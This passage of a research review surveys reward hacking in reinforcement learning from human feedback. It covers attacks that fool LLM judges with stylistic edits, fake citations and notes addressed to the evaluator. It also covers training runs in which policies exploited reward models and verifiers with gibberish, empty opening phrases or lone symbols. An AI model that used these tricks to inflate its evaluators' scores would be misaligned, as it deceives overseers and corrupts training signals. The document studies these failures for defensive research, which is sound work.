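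Attackers can also change an answer's style without changing its content. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses among eight kinds of stylistic edit and learns from the judge's scores which ones work. With 25 attempts per question, it raised the average score from each of five judges, including o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 1.3 to 2.0 points on a nine-point scale. When the task was reviewing research papers, the average score DeepSeek-R1 gave rose from 5.67 to 7.63, but o3-mini's rose only from 7.43 to 7.67.

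Some of this gain may be luck, because the method keeps the versions that score highest. Edits chosen at random also raised DeepSeek-R1's average, to 7.31. Giving the same content an extra point or two is an error, but a much smaller one than preferring gibberish to a good answer.

More recent judges still have weaknesses of this kind. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that adding fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every judge that writes out its assessment, including Anthropic's Opus with extended reasoning. A note addressed to the evaluator was especially effective against small judges and reversed 77.3% of Qwen3.5-4B's correct verdicts.

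### Access, transfer and benchmark accuracy

None of these attacks needed the target's gradients:

| Attack | Access during the search | Where the results also worked |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The reward model's scores | New prompts |
| Raina and colleagues | A small stand-in judge | Some larger judges |
| Zheng and colleagues | Queries to the judge | New prompts and benchmarks |
| Li and colleagues | A judge's token probabilities | Other judges and a 70B reward model |
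| Yang and colleagues | 25 scores per question | Few other judges |

A policy in reinforcement learning has the same access to the reward model as the gibberish attacker, since it receives a score for each output. Keeping the reward model's weights secret therefore does little to stop the policy from finding the reward model's errors.

Whether an attack transfers seems to depend on the weakness it uses. Li and colleagues used a three-billion-parameter Llama model to find attack strings, then tried them on a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters. The larger model gave at least 4 out of 5 to 80.9% of bad answers with the strings and 37.7% without them. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026), small changes to images that raised the scores given by small open judges also raised those given by GPT-5.

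The style attacks transferred poorly between judges because the judges reward different styles. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored special characters, while o3-mini penalized them. A panel of different judges might cancel out some of these preferences, but all five judges that Yang and colleagues tested favored longer answers and italics.

High benchmark accuracy did not guarantee robustness in any of these studies. The top model on RewardBench 2 scored gibberish higher than GPT-5's answers in all 800 comparisons. Benchmarks rarely test for gibberish because they mostly contain plausible answers. In the rewording tests, the most accurate of the seven reward models that output a number lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes.

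Size did not reliably predict robustness either. On the general questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted nearly empty responses more than five times as often as Qwen2.5-7B. The much lower rates for o1 and Claude 4 suggest that some stronger judges resist the crudest attacks. However, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested ten judges against 15 kinds of attack and found no model family that was robust to all of them.

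## Early training from human feedback: frozen reward models, degenerate text and the KL penalty

The first researchers to train deep learning systems on human comparisons wanted good behavior and used ordinary training algorithms. In some of their runs, the learned score kept rising while the behavior got worse. Because the researchers weren't trying to attack their reward models, these runs are more direct evidence than a deliberate attack of whether ordinary training can reach adversarial inputs.

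### Frozen reward models in simulated tasks and games

In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training. To test whether the timing mattered, they also ran a version that collected every comparison at the beginning. In that version, a program supplied 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, always preferring the clip with the higher true reward.

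The version with only early labels performed poorly. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same movements. Christiano and colleagues explain that an agent reaches new situations as it improves, so a reward model trained on early clips captures only part of the true reward. Here the reward model had apparently learned that missing the ball is bad, and little else. The failure was mild because the reward was incomplete rather than wildly wrong.

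*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reported more serious failures. The researchers trained agents on nine games, using an expert player's demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most runs, a program again supplied the comparisons, based on the game's score, which the researchers had blacked out on the screen. After a run succeeded, they froze its reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

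The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a reward model that was still learning, even though having a finished reward model from the start should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behavior that the reward model overrated.

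An ordinary accuracy check might not have revealed the problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, a reward model trained on the program's labels tracked the true score reasonably well on play by the agent it had trained with. But a new agent starting from scratch may try things the first agent never did, which no comparison would cover.

With continuing feedback, similar exploits appeared but did not last. In some runs the score dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. Once an exploit became common in the agent's play, it also appeared in the clips sent for comparison, and the new labels corrected the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues, who compare this process to adversarial training, found persistent reward hacking only when feedback had stopped.

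Human labelers sometimes deliberately rewarded the wrong behavior, a problem that doesn't arise in the easier case where labels follow the game's score. They preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the reward model learned to reward those movements for their own sake. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits," where the agent repeated the same fruitless behavior. More labels of the same kind would not remove these pits.

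### GPT-2 and the meaningless string

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released that year. They trained it to continue passages from books in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" first tested its method with a reward that could be computed without human raters. The reward was the log odds from a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. A score of 0 means the classifier gives both labels equal probability, and a score of +8 means it gives the positive label a probability of 99.97%. GPT-2 was given a passage of 32 to 64 tokens and generated the next 24.

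When this score was the only reward, the policy stopped writing coherent English. Ziegler and colleagues published two continuations for each of three passages, and all six were the same string: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The policy's average score was about +8.0.

They also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many outputs. The continuations then varied but were still gibberish, with fragments such as "Love this ride instantly tightly." The average score was again about +8.0.

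The classifier judged sentiment, not grammar, and words like "easily" and "love" are plausible signs of a happy customer. The failure is therefore partly due to the score not requiring grammatical text. But the designers wanted a positive continuation of a story, and by that standard the string is an adversarial input. Ordinary reinforcement learning found it, starting from a model that wrote sensible sentences.

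### The penalized reward

To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here r is the learned score for output y given prompt x, π is the policy in training, ρ is the original language model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy makes an output 22,000 times as likely as the original model did, the logarithm is 10, so with a β of 0.1 the penalty is 1 point. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence from the original model.

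Ziegler and colleagues credit the idea to Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who published work on KL control for sequence models in 2017, using rewards based on music theory. In 2019, Jaques's group applied a modified version to human preferences in conversation.

The KL penalty had three purposes. It encouraged variety, as an entropy bonus does. It kept the policy near the kind of text for which the reward model's scores were valid. In the two style tasks, it was part of the objective, because the human raters judged style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

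The KL divergence can be split into two parts, which makes it clear why an entropy bonus alone was not enough:

KL(π‖ρ) = −entropy(π) − E[log ρ(y)], with y drawn from π

The first part falls as the policy's outputs become more varied. The second is large when the original model assigns those outputs low probability. An entropy bonus includes only the first part, so it rewards varied gibberish. The second part penalizes gibberish heavily, because GPT-2 gives such strings extremely low probabilities.

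For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the policy near a target KL divergence of 10 nats for positive text and 6 for descriptive text. When the divergence exceeded the target, β rose by up to 2% at each update. For the summaries, they used a fixed β of 0.1 on news and 0.03 on Reddit posts.

With the penalty in place, 5,000 human comparisons were enough for good results. Raters preferred the tuned model's continuations to those of the original GPT-2 88% of the time for positive text and 86% for descriptive text. For positive text, they also preferred the tuned model's continuations to those of a model trained on the review classifier 77% of the time.

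### Failures that stayed fluent

On summarization, the models trained only with reinforcement learning, using 60,000 human labels, mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Copied sentences made up 71% of their summaries of Reddit posts and 98% of their summaries of news articles. Even so, raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news.

Copying made the summaries accurate. In a small check, the researchers found that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries contained only claims that the source supported, compared with 6 of 30 on each task for GPT-2 before this training. But the researchers had wanted summaries in the model's own words. They had not told raters to penalize copying, and they suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy.

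The KL penalty could do little about this, because copied sentences are fluent and the original model sometimes copied too. Fresh labels did not fix it either, because the raters liked the copies. The reward model here had learned to match the labels, but the labels differed from what the designers wanted.

Fresh labels did improve summaries in the raters' judgment. Raters preferred summaries from a policy trained with continuing feedback about 65% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model had learned only from the original model's outputs. The timing of the labels made no clear difference on the style tasks, perhaps because those tasks needed so little data.

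A programming mistake produced a more extreme case of fluent failure by reversing the sign of the reward. That alone would normally lead to incoherent text, but the mistake also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training still favored natural language while rewarding the content raters would score lowest. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

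Ziegler and colleagues also tried having the reward model share a network with the policy, hoping that the reward model would improve along with the policy and become harder to exploit. This didn't work, because they had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model but 2 million training episodes for the policy.

Continuous labeling was also difficult to run. A bug in any part of the system broke the whole process, and by the time the researchers noticed a careless rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. They recommended working in batches instead, collecting labels, training a reward model, training the policy against it, and repeating. The reward model is again frozen while the policy trains, so the KL penalty has to limit how far the policy can exploit its errors.

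### Summaries under weaker and weaker penalties

Stiennon and colleagues adopted the batch approach and measured the effect of weakening the penalty. They trained several policies, each with a different β, against one early version of their reward model, and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

A little optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human preference fell behind the reward model's predictions and then declined. Eventually the reward model was anti-correlated with human preference, giving higher scores to policies that people liked less.

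The published examples of over-optimized summaries come from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the original model. For a summary at the task's 48-token limit, that is 5.2 nats per token, so the policy made a typical token about 180 times as likely as the original model did. By the usual formula, best-of-n would need an n of roughly 10^109 to reach the same divergence.

These summaries share odd stock phrases and misspellings. One about a broken refrigerator begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Many end with a misspelled plea for help. Summaries of posts about a lazy coworker, a roommate's rent and a girlfriend's conversations with her ex also mention "compromise" offers that are absent from the human-written summaries.

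Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. GPT-2's single string was quite different. The reward model was trained to compare summaries and had presumably learned to reward content that matched the post, so the policy had to keep some of that content to score well.

The main results came from training with a β of 0.05, and people preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones. The final reward model agreed with raters on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from the larger policy before reinforcement learning and 62.3% afterward. Agreement between raters also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4% (the second figure is uncertain by about 6 points), so the trained policy's summaries were probably just harder to tell apart.

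### What the penalty does at its optimum

The policy that maximizes the penalized reward has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, substitute it into the penalized reward. For any policy π, the average reward minus the penalty equals

β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical.

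Each output's new probability is therefore proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β). Suppose a meaningless string has an original probability of 10^−40 and scores 6 points above ordinary text, all of which has the same score. The string becomes more likely than everything else combined if exp(6/β) exceeds 10^40, which requires β below about 0.065.

| β | Share of the optimal policy's outputs |
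|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 1 in 90 trillion |
| 0.07 | 0.17% |
| 0.065 | 55% |
| 0.06 | 99.96% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% |

The change is abrupt. A developer who lowered β from 0.10 to 0.07 would probably not see the string, but a further cut to 0.06 would make the optimal policy produce it almost every time.

This threshold rises if there are many such strings and falls if some ordinary outputs are also very good. If there are 10 billion such strings, their combined probability is 10^−30, and they take over at a β of about 0.087. With a single string, if 1 ordinary output in 1,000 is excellent and scores 3 points above the rest, the string takes over only at a β below about 0.035.

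The penalty is much weaker against bad outputs that were already plausible under the original model. With a β of 0.1, a fluent but bad answer with an original probability of 1 in 1,000 and a reward lead of 1 point would make up 96% of the optimal policy's outputs. The penalty depends on how improbable an output was under the original model, not on how bad it is, which is why copied sentences could persist despite it.

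Training may also stop well short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible policy for the sentiment task by reweighting many samples from the original model. After 2 million continuations, their trained policies still scored significantly lower than the optimum at the same KL divergence, though more training mostly closed the gap. So even when a weak penalty makes gibberish optimal in theory, training may never reach a string with a probability of 10^−40 under the original model.

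### The penalty as early stopping

Human judgments are too expensive for measuring in detail how quality rises and falls, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They generated labels for 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

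With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

- best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a describes the early improvement and b describes the damage from further optimization. For best-of-n, if a were 1 and b were 0.25, the gold score would peak at 4 nats and return to its starting value at 16 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

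Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood optimization better. Larger policies did not exploit the proxies more. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. The researchers compared only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

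The researchers then varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. At a given KL divergence, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but its gold score was no better. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping an unpenalized run at the same point. On this evidence, the penalty limits how much the policy is optimized but does not direct the optimization toward real improvements.

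Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far the policy can move from its recent versions. That limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

Their formula also implies that fresh labels help. If the policy covers the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is higher by b · d · log k, assuming that a and b stay the same and that the rounds' distances sum to d. However, the gold model can't reveal errors in human judgment. Gao and colleagues cite an example from Christiano and colleagues, in which a simulated robotic hand learned only to appear to grasp a ball, and this satisfied the people watching.

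### When errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if very large scoring errors are common enough. Thomas Kwa and colleagues studied these heavy-tailed errors in 2024, and a small calculation shows how the failure arises.

Suppose the chance of an output scoring above t is 1/t², and these high scores are all errors. A score above a million then has a probability of 10^−12. If a policy writes one of these outputs 0.1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the original model, its average score rises by about 1,000 points or more. Its KL divergence is at most 0.001 × log(10^12), or 0.028 nats, so even a β of 1,000 would subtract only 28 points.

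The designers would see a huge improvement in the score and almost no change in the policy, while 99.9% of the outputs were no better than before. Raising t further increases the reward gained relative to the KL penalty, so no value of β is large enough to prevent this.

If the chance of a score above t is e^−t instead, producing only outputs that score above t requires a KL divergence of about t nats, so each extra point of reward adds roughly one nat. A β somewhat above 1 then removes the incentive to pursue ever higher scores. With normally distributed errors, large scores are rarer still, and the penalized reward always has a well-defined optimum.

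A real reward model can't have a power-law tail that continues forever, because there are finitely many responses of a given length and each gets a finite score. In practice, it matters how quickly high-scoring errors become rare over the range that training can explore.

### How much movement the data can support

Aouad and colleagues connect the KL budget to the amount of human feedback. Besides their limit on the gain from M comparisons, they prove a limit from the KL divergence K, assuming that true rewards are normally distributed. Starting from a policy that ignores the rewards, the average gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t, where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards. The best choice of t gives a limit of σ√(2K). Together the two limits are

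gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If p is 1%, then 65,000 comparisons support about 7.2 nats of movement, and 650,000 support about 9.5. Beyond that point, a larger KL budget can't raise the limit, and the policy risks overoptimizing the reward model. Ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more nats.

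Ziegler and colleagues' targets of 6 and 10 nats are in this range, while Stiennon and colleagues' garbled summaries came from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats. The comparison is rough because nobody knows the right value of p for real prompts, and because reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data using best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses, and by reweighting those responses by exp(r/β), following the formula for the optimal policy. Growth with log M fitted almost as well as the predicted growth with √(log M), so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact square root. The researchers did not train a policy with reinforcement learning or use human labels.

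In September 2026, they described the consensus recipe against overoptimization as keeping the policy within a set KL divergence of a reference policy. Their description summarizes the research rather than counting how many developers do this. The case for a KL penalty is weaker when a reliable program checks the answers, because the reward then stays valid however far the policy moves.

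## Training experiments on whether a policy reaches adversarial inputs

An attack can prove that a reward model has adversarial inputs, but not that a policy will find them during training. Several groups have tested this by training policies against learned objectives and recording what those policies ended up writing.

### The sampling argument and the reply to it

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the policy samples. In the simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, the training procedure draws an output y, scores it, and changes the weights θ of the policy π by

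θ ← θ + α · (r(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y)

where α is a step size and b is a baseline, such as the average score. An output that the policy never draws never enters the formula, however high it would score. That is why 10 million draws from a fixed policy are very unlikely to reinforce a one-in-a-trillion output. (Some researchers start from the same fact when they argue that reward is not what a trained agent pursues.)

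A policy can learn to produce an adversarial output without sampling it at the start of training. Suppose the output combines four unusual choices, each with an independent chance of 1 in 1,000. If only the full combination scores well, 10 million samples will almost certainly not include it. But if each choice adds a point by itself, each will appear about 10,000 times in those samples, and training can make all four common. Once each has a probability of one half, the policy will produce the full combination in about 1 of every 16 outputs.

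The policy also uses the same weights for every question. A trick that works on only one question can be rewarded only in the few samples drawn each time that question comes up, while a trick that works on every question can be rewarded throughout training. Ordinary training should therefore favor general tricks that the policy already sometimes produces.

### Process reward models under edits, gradients and training

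In *Reward Under Attack*, Rishabh Tiwari and colleagues tested process reward models from two developers, Skywork and Qwen, in three ways. The Skywork models estimate after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so the researchers used the last estimate as the solution's score. The Qwen model is designed to find the first wrong step, so they used its lowest step score.

The researchers first tested eight kinds of edit to worked solutions. Rephrasing a solution or changing its wordiness usually moved the scores of the two 7-billion-parameter models by less than 0.1, as it should. The models responded less consistently to edits that introduced errors. When the researchers paired a solution with the wrong question, such as a solution about a man's walk to work with a question about the length of a rope, the Skywork model's score typically fell by about 0.8, but the Qwen model's hardly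 changed. When they inserted an unfounded assumption, the Qwen model's score often fell by a full point but also often barely moved.

Next they searched for tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition. They treated each added token as a mixture of the whole vocabulary, adjusted the mixtures by following the gradient of the score, and gradually forced each one toward a single real token. They then added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions from the 2025 competition.

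| Process reward model | 2024 score, nothing added | 2024 score, 100 tokens | 2025 score, nothing added | 2025 score, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The Qwen model looks robust here, but that may be due more to the search than to the model, because the search finished below its starting score. The search also had to keep the flawed solution. Since a solution's score is the score of its lowest step, added text could help only by changing how the model scored the bad steps.

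A policy has no such restriction. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the 2024 problems, with the process reward model's score as the only reward. When the Qwen model provided that score, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen model had resisted the gradient search better than the other scorers, but it penalizes wrong steps, and the policy had learned to leave out any step that might be wrong.

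Training against the smaller Skywork model raised the reward from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The trained policy wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. To see what earned the reward, the researchers rephrased its solutions to the 2025 problems while keeping the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the original policy and 0.641 for the trained one. Rephrasing lowered the trained policy's score to 0.472, which removed 43% of the gain.

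The accuracy figures are weak evidence by themselves. A model this small can solve almost none of these problems whatever the reward, and 3–4% is about one problem in a set of 30. Eight solutions are also too few to rank the three scorers with confidence. The collapse to an empty sentence doesn't depend on either number. The 43% figure calls for some caution because the check that rephrasing barely affects ordinary solutions used the larger Skywork model. The remaining 57% doesn't mean that reasoning improved, since nearly all the answers were still wrong.

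In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, the 7-billion-parameter policy began stopping after one correct step at around the 100th iteration. Given the equation |2n − 7| = 3, for example, it correctly split the problem into two cases, then stopped without solving either. Training against a supervised process reward model led to reward hacking substantially sooner and moved the policy further from its starting point.

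### A judge that accepted an opening phrase

Zhao and colleagues began testing nearly empty responses after a training run collapsed. In that run, the policy had 7 billion parameters and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B. The judge received each response with the question and the correct answer, and gave a reward of 1 if the response matched the answer and 0 otherwise. Training used 30,000 questions with four responses each and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01.

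During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and most of the rest with a one-sentence promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

This policy could easily find the adversarial input because many sensible solutions begin with such a phrase. It only had to stop there a few times and receive a reward. If it initially did so once in 10,000 responses, a run of this size would contain about a dozen examples even without reinforcement.

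It is less clear why such a large judge accepted these responses. Within the Qwen2.5 family, errors were rare at 0.5 billion parameters, common at 1.5 to 3 billion, less common at 7 to 14 billion, and common again at 32 to 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models solve the question and then compare the stored answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. Hiding the question from the 72-billion-parameter judge cut its error rate on grade-school mathematics from 87.6% to zero, which fits that explanation, but on a set of general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

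The researchers then trained new judges on 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 opening sentences labeled as wrong. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted their ten test phrases 0.1% of the time. The same model accepted them 12.6% of the time before any of this training and 1.1% after training on the graded answers alone, so the opening sentences account for only a small part of the improvement. Testing on a fixed list of phrases also can't show what a policy would find in a new run against the new judge.

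### Verifiers that policies exploited and verifiers they didn't

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the same policy against several verifiers, models that compare a final answer with the correct one. A program checked each answer first, and the verifier rechecked only the answers the program rejected. The answers the program accepted were almost always correct, but it also rejected some correct ones, such as 45° when the stored answer was π/4. The policy had 7 billion parameters, and training used no KL penalty and 8,192 responses per iteration.

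An ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model, used as the verifier, raised the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks to 57.3, from 55.0 with the program alone. The researchers then fine-tuned this verifier on about 20,000 examples. Among answers that the program had rejected, the fine-tuned verifier recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

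The more accurate verifier was a worse target. After about 450 iterations, or 3.7 million responses, the verifier's reward surged while the reward calculated from GPT-4o's grading fell steeply. The policy was giving final answers of a single symbol, such as "{", or a long string of random characters. In its written reasoning on a problem whose answer was 0.3, the verifier treated a lone bracket as {0.3}, a set containing the correct number. Policies also exploited this verifier on a second mathematics dataset by iteration 400 and on general science questions after about 200 iterations.

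A policy could easily produce a lone bracket by accident when it garbles the formatting of its answer. It is less obvious how the policy reached the random strings, and the published examples don't show the intermediate stages.

Huang and colleagues also tried 13 kinds of bad answer on each verifier, using 471 problems. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 18.8% of them on average and the original 12.3%. The original accepted gibberish more often, 20.8% of the time against 10.6%, but the policy trained against it never exploited this weakness. A third verifier accepted gibberish 18.1% of the time, yet training against it still raised the average score on the second mathematics dataset from 58.7 to 60.6, with no sign of hacking. Both verifiers had adversarial inputs that the policy did not find during training.

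The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the original verifier. Another possible explanation is that the two verifiers received different prompts. The fine-tuned verifier's prompt included the question, while the original's contained only the two answers, at least in the accuracy tests. Hiding the question made Zhao and colleagues' judges harder to fool. Chance may also have contributed.

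One verifier, xVerify-3B, did well in both kinds of test. It accepted only 0.4% of the bad answers, and over 550 iterations the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's grading. xVerify-3B gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers argue that written reasoning creates more opportunities for misleading text to influence a verifier's verdict.

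### Image generators with and without the reward's gradient

A language model policy receives only scores for its outputs. Designers of image generators can give the generator much more information. Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. If the reward model is differentiable, a designer can compute directly how to change the generator's weights:

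∇θ r(x) = (∂x/∂θ)ᵀ · ∇ₓ r(x), where x is the finished image

For a 512 × 512 color image, the last term contains 786,432 numbers, one for each color value. Each number gives the effect of a small change in that value, including changes that the generator has never produced. The sampling argument is therefore much weaker here. With text, choosing words is a discrete step, so designers can't pass the gradient through it directly.

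The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a direct method, DRaFT, with a sampling method, DDPO. DRaFT sends the reward's gradient back through the last few denoising steps. DDPO treats denoising as a series of decisions and learns from the scores of finished images. DDPO works with rewards that have no gradient, but it needs more samples than DRaFT.

The direct method is efficient, but the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) warns that it can produce images with high rewards and lower quality. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) applies the reward's gradient only at the last denoising step. It also keeps the original training loss as a second term, similar in purpose to a KL penalty, because tuning on the reward alone could make the generator overfit to the reward.

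Sampling can also change images in unwanted ways. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), DDPO turned natural-looking pictures into stylized artwork when the reward was a learned aesthetic score. When rewarded for images that are hard to compress, the generator added fine noise, but noise is hard to compress, so that reward contained no error to exploit. *DPOK* (2023) combined sampling with a KL penalty and kept the images realistic, whereas an earlier supervised method that gave more weight to high-reward images often produced oversaturated ones.

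*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) treats overoptimization as a problem for both sampling and gradient methods, and tests its own sampling methods against DDPO and a gradient method, AlignProp. The two families also differ in speed, stability and the precautions that designers add, so the effect of the gradient is hard to isolate. Gradient methods clearly reach a high score faster, but sampling can also reach a style that the scorer overrates.

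### Policy size, training time and exploration

Gao and colleagues did not see a policy of 6 billion parameters exploit a learned objective sooner than one of 1.2 billion, and experiments from 2026 give mixed results on whether larger policies do so. Larger policies should be sooner if exploiting the objective takes skill.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical questions, with a model judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 iterations, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and counted how many of these marks all three members of a stronger panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rejected.

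With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of wrong marks rose from 39% to 65% for a 7-billion-parameter policy. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave better answers by the panel's standard, but their shares of wrong marks also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter policy's share stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

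Longer training therefore did more damage under the weak judge. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at iteration 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by iteration 450. The policy trained against the stronger judge kept its gains.

The wrongly credited answers were fluent and on topic. In 36% of about 53,000 cases across the medical and science runs, an answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied or omitted, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. These proportions hardly changed during training, so the policies seem to have caused more of the errors the judges already made. This looks more like amplifying a systematic bias than discovering a strange input.

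Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) did find an effect of policy size in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their policies wrote pairs of stories, a judge picked the better one, and training made the winner more likely relative to the loser. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on readers' votes, measured quality. When the training judge was a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest quality but peaked at about step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and two smaller ones peaked near the end of the run at step 460.

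Against a judge of the same size that gives only a verdict, larger policies did better and showed no early decline. This was surprising because the reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories. Loosening the constraint keeping the policy near its starting point also helped, at least in a limited run with a verdict-only judge. The peak quality rating was 357 with the tightest setting and 1,122 with the loosest.

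These ratings also rely on a learned judge. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from training with the verdict-only judge in only 42 of 80 cases. Highly rated stories could also follow a template. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only policy's best checkpoint began with the same line.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger policies hack less in models that answer questions about images, but the rate was still 11.9% at 32 billion parameters under the better of two reward designs. *SimHack* (2026), a study of how to predict when detectable hacking will begin, varied model size, the number of sampled responses, the learning rate and the order of the prompts. The onset of hacking shifted with these choices, so a run that ends without hacking is weak evidence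 that a longer run, or one with different settings, would also avoid it.

### Gibberish, empty templates and style

| Training run | What the scorer checked | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues, Qwen scorer | Wrong steps | One empty sentence |
| Tiwari and colleagues, Skywork scorer | Chance of success | Elaborate, flawed solutions |
| *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* | Individual steps | One correct step |
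| Zhao and colleagues | Match with a known answer | An opening phrase |
| Huang and colleagues, fine-tuned verifier | Match with a known answer | Single symbols and random characters |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak judge | A list of criteria | Partial or implied answers |

A KL penalty can outweigh the reward for long gibberish, but it barely discourages an empty template. If the original model would write only an opening phrase once in 10,000 responses, always writing it costs just 9.2 nats, or 0.09 points with a coefficient of 0.01. A policy that would otherwise earn 0.5 by solving half the problems could earn 0.9 from the phrase and still come out ahead. (Zhao and colleagues rescaled their rewards during training, so this is only a rough guide to their run.)

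Ordinary training has reached long gibberish mainly when nothing kept the policy near its starting point, as in Huang and colleagues' run and the early GPT-2 experiment. The dedicated gibberish attacker had no KL penalty either. Empty templates arise only if the policy can stop early and the scorer either doesn't require an answer or fails to detect that one is missing. Misleading style and partial answers require only a scorer that already overrates them, because the policy produces some of them from the beginning. On this evidence, misleading style and partial answers are the hardest of the three kinds of input for a KL penalty to prevent. Mahmoud and colleagues found that they increased under a weak judge despite a penalty with the same 0.01 coefficient.

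## Planning and design against learned predictors whose errors can be measured

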